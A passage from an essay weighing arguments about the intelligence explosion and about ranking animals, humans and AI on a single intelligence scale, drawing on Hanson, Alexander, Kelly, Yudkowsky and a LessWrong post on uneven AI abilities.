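Kelly also asks why people assume that intelligence can go far beyond the human level, since it may have a limit and we may already be near it. Aaronson answers that the human brain had to fit through the birth canal and run on little energy, and that there was no evolutionary pressure to be good at algebraic number theory. We can discuss this limit for one ability at a time. In arithmetic, for example, calculators passed us long ago.

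### A box of steroids

The economist Robin Hanson made fun of the intelligence explosion in *The Betterness Explosion* (2011). He imagined somebody who discovers a theory of "betterness" and uses it to improve his health, wealth and work. It also helps him improve the theory, which makes him better still, until he rules the world. Nobody fears this, because there is little reason to expect a single theory that improves everything we care about. Hanson thought "intelligence" in stories about an intelligence explosion means little more than mental betterness. Making something smarter means improving many of its useful abilities, and theories that do so are rare.

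Hanson allowed one exception. If something holds back many abilities at once, removing it can improve them all, as when a drugged person recovers. Alexander would say that small neural networks are a similar case, because he thinks a network gets better at a wide range of tasks when it is made bigger and given more training data. The LLaMA models partly support this, but each further improvement of the same size took ten times as much computing power, so Hanson can still say that there is no easy or fast way to improve many abilities at once.

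In Alexander's example of the steroid box, anyone strong enough to open the lid can take the steroids and become stronger. He says that writing and iodine supplements have already increased human intelligence in this way, and that an AI better than people at designing chips could increase intelligence again by making bigger AI systems possible.

A single box makes the strongman stronger only once, so an explosion requires each dose to make him strong enough to open the next box. Suppose the lids require strengths of 100, 110, 120 and so on, and he starts at 100. If every box adds 12, he reaches 112, then 124, then 136, and can open every lid. If the first box adds 12 but each later one adds half as much as the one before, he reaches 112 and then 118, and can't open the third lid, which requires 120.

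All these numbers measure his ability to open lids. We don't need to know whether he could beat Tyson at boxing, and even a machine that could only open lids would get through the boxes if the contents made it better at opening them. So the example needs one capacity that can be used to increase itself, not a ranking of all agents. The equivalent question for AI is how much better a mind gets when it uses its abilities to improve minds, which Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) calls the "returns on cognitive reinvestment".

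*Three types of intelligence explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) doesn't need such a ranking either. It describes loops in which AI improves its own software, designs better chips, or helps produce more of them. We can measure each loop separately, for example by how much computing power a new program needs to match an old one, or by how many chips a factory makes.

A critic can object that improving AI isn't a single capacity. Vinding, in *When Machines Improve Machines*, argues that even a million times as many programmers would soon run short of hardware and energy, and that removing these bottlenecks requires improving the whole economy. Pinker and Kelly make the same point about experiments, which take time however fast the scientists think. If thinking and experiments each take half the time of a project, thinking a thousand times faster makes the project only about twice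 as fast. These objections make an intelligence explosion less likely or slower, but the idea is still coherent.

Alexander's correlations matter for predicting what an intelligence explosion would produce. Steroids make muscles grow all over the body, so the strongman would get better at boxing too. If each box improved only his grip on lids, he would become extraordinarily good at opening boxes without improving at anything else. An AI that got better at designing chips would surpass people in most fields only if the better chips improved its other abilities. To predict that, we need evidence of a common cause, such as the effect of computing power on language models.

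### Mouse, human and machine on one line

Popular accounts of AI often include a chart with a small animal at the bottom, an ordinary person and a genius above it, and a machine rising past them all. Kelly criticizes one such chart in Bostrom's book for treating intelligence as a single quantity, like loudness. He asks where on it we would put a parrot, a dolphin, an octopus and a squirrel, which he says can remember where it hid thousands of acorns. A commentary in the magazine The New Atlantis agrees with him. Its author thinks it isn't meaningful to ask whether dogs, chimpanzees or crows are the most intelligent, because dogs are better than chimpanzees at reading people's faces and voices, and crows are better than dogs with tools. The writer Hanania suggests that arguments about g may have led people to imagine every species and machine on one line.

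AI is even harder to place on a single scale. *Let’s stop making “Intelligence scale” graphs with humans and AI*, a 2025 LessWrong post, reports that Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote 401 words when asked for exactly 269. The same model could program in Python and speak dozens of languages, but needed hundreds of hours to finish a *Pokémon* game. The post's author can't imagine a person with this mix of abilities, and concludes that AI abilities have "very sharp edges". A system may match an expert at one task but be useless at another that seems closely related.

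Some of these advantages didn't last. One commenter said that OpenAI's o3, released the day after the post, got the 269 words right. Another pointed out that a language model handles text in chunks that aren't whole words, so the task is more like asking a person to speak until they have said 269 words beginning with T. But the fact that one weakness disappeared doesn't show that the others will disappear as quickly.

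The commenter who makes the strongest defence of the charts accepts that abilities are uneven, but expects AI to go from worse than people at almost everything to better at almost everything in less than five years. Before and after this period, nearly all reasonable weightings of abilities would agree on whether the machine belongs above or below the person, so a single line would rank them correctly, but during it the machine has no definite place on the line.

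This excuses the chart for some uses but not others. Someone explaining that machines may overtake people can ignore five years on a chart that begins with mice. But a hospital deciding during those years whether to let an AI read its scans would learn nothing from seeing the AI's dot slightly above or below the human's. Even a chart with everything in the right order can mislead about distances, because nobody has measured how far apart the mouse, the person and the machine should be. The post's author thinks that even if AI does surpass people broadly, the line will have described the trend poorly. Based on current progress, he expects a machine that is superhuman at group theory while still only moderately good at ordering pizza.
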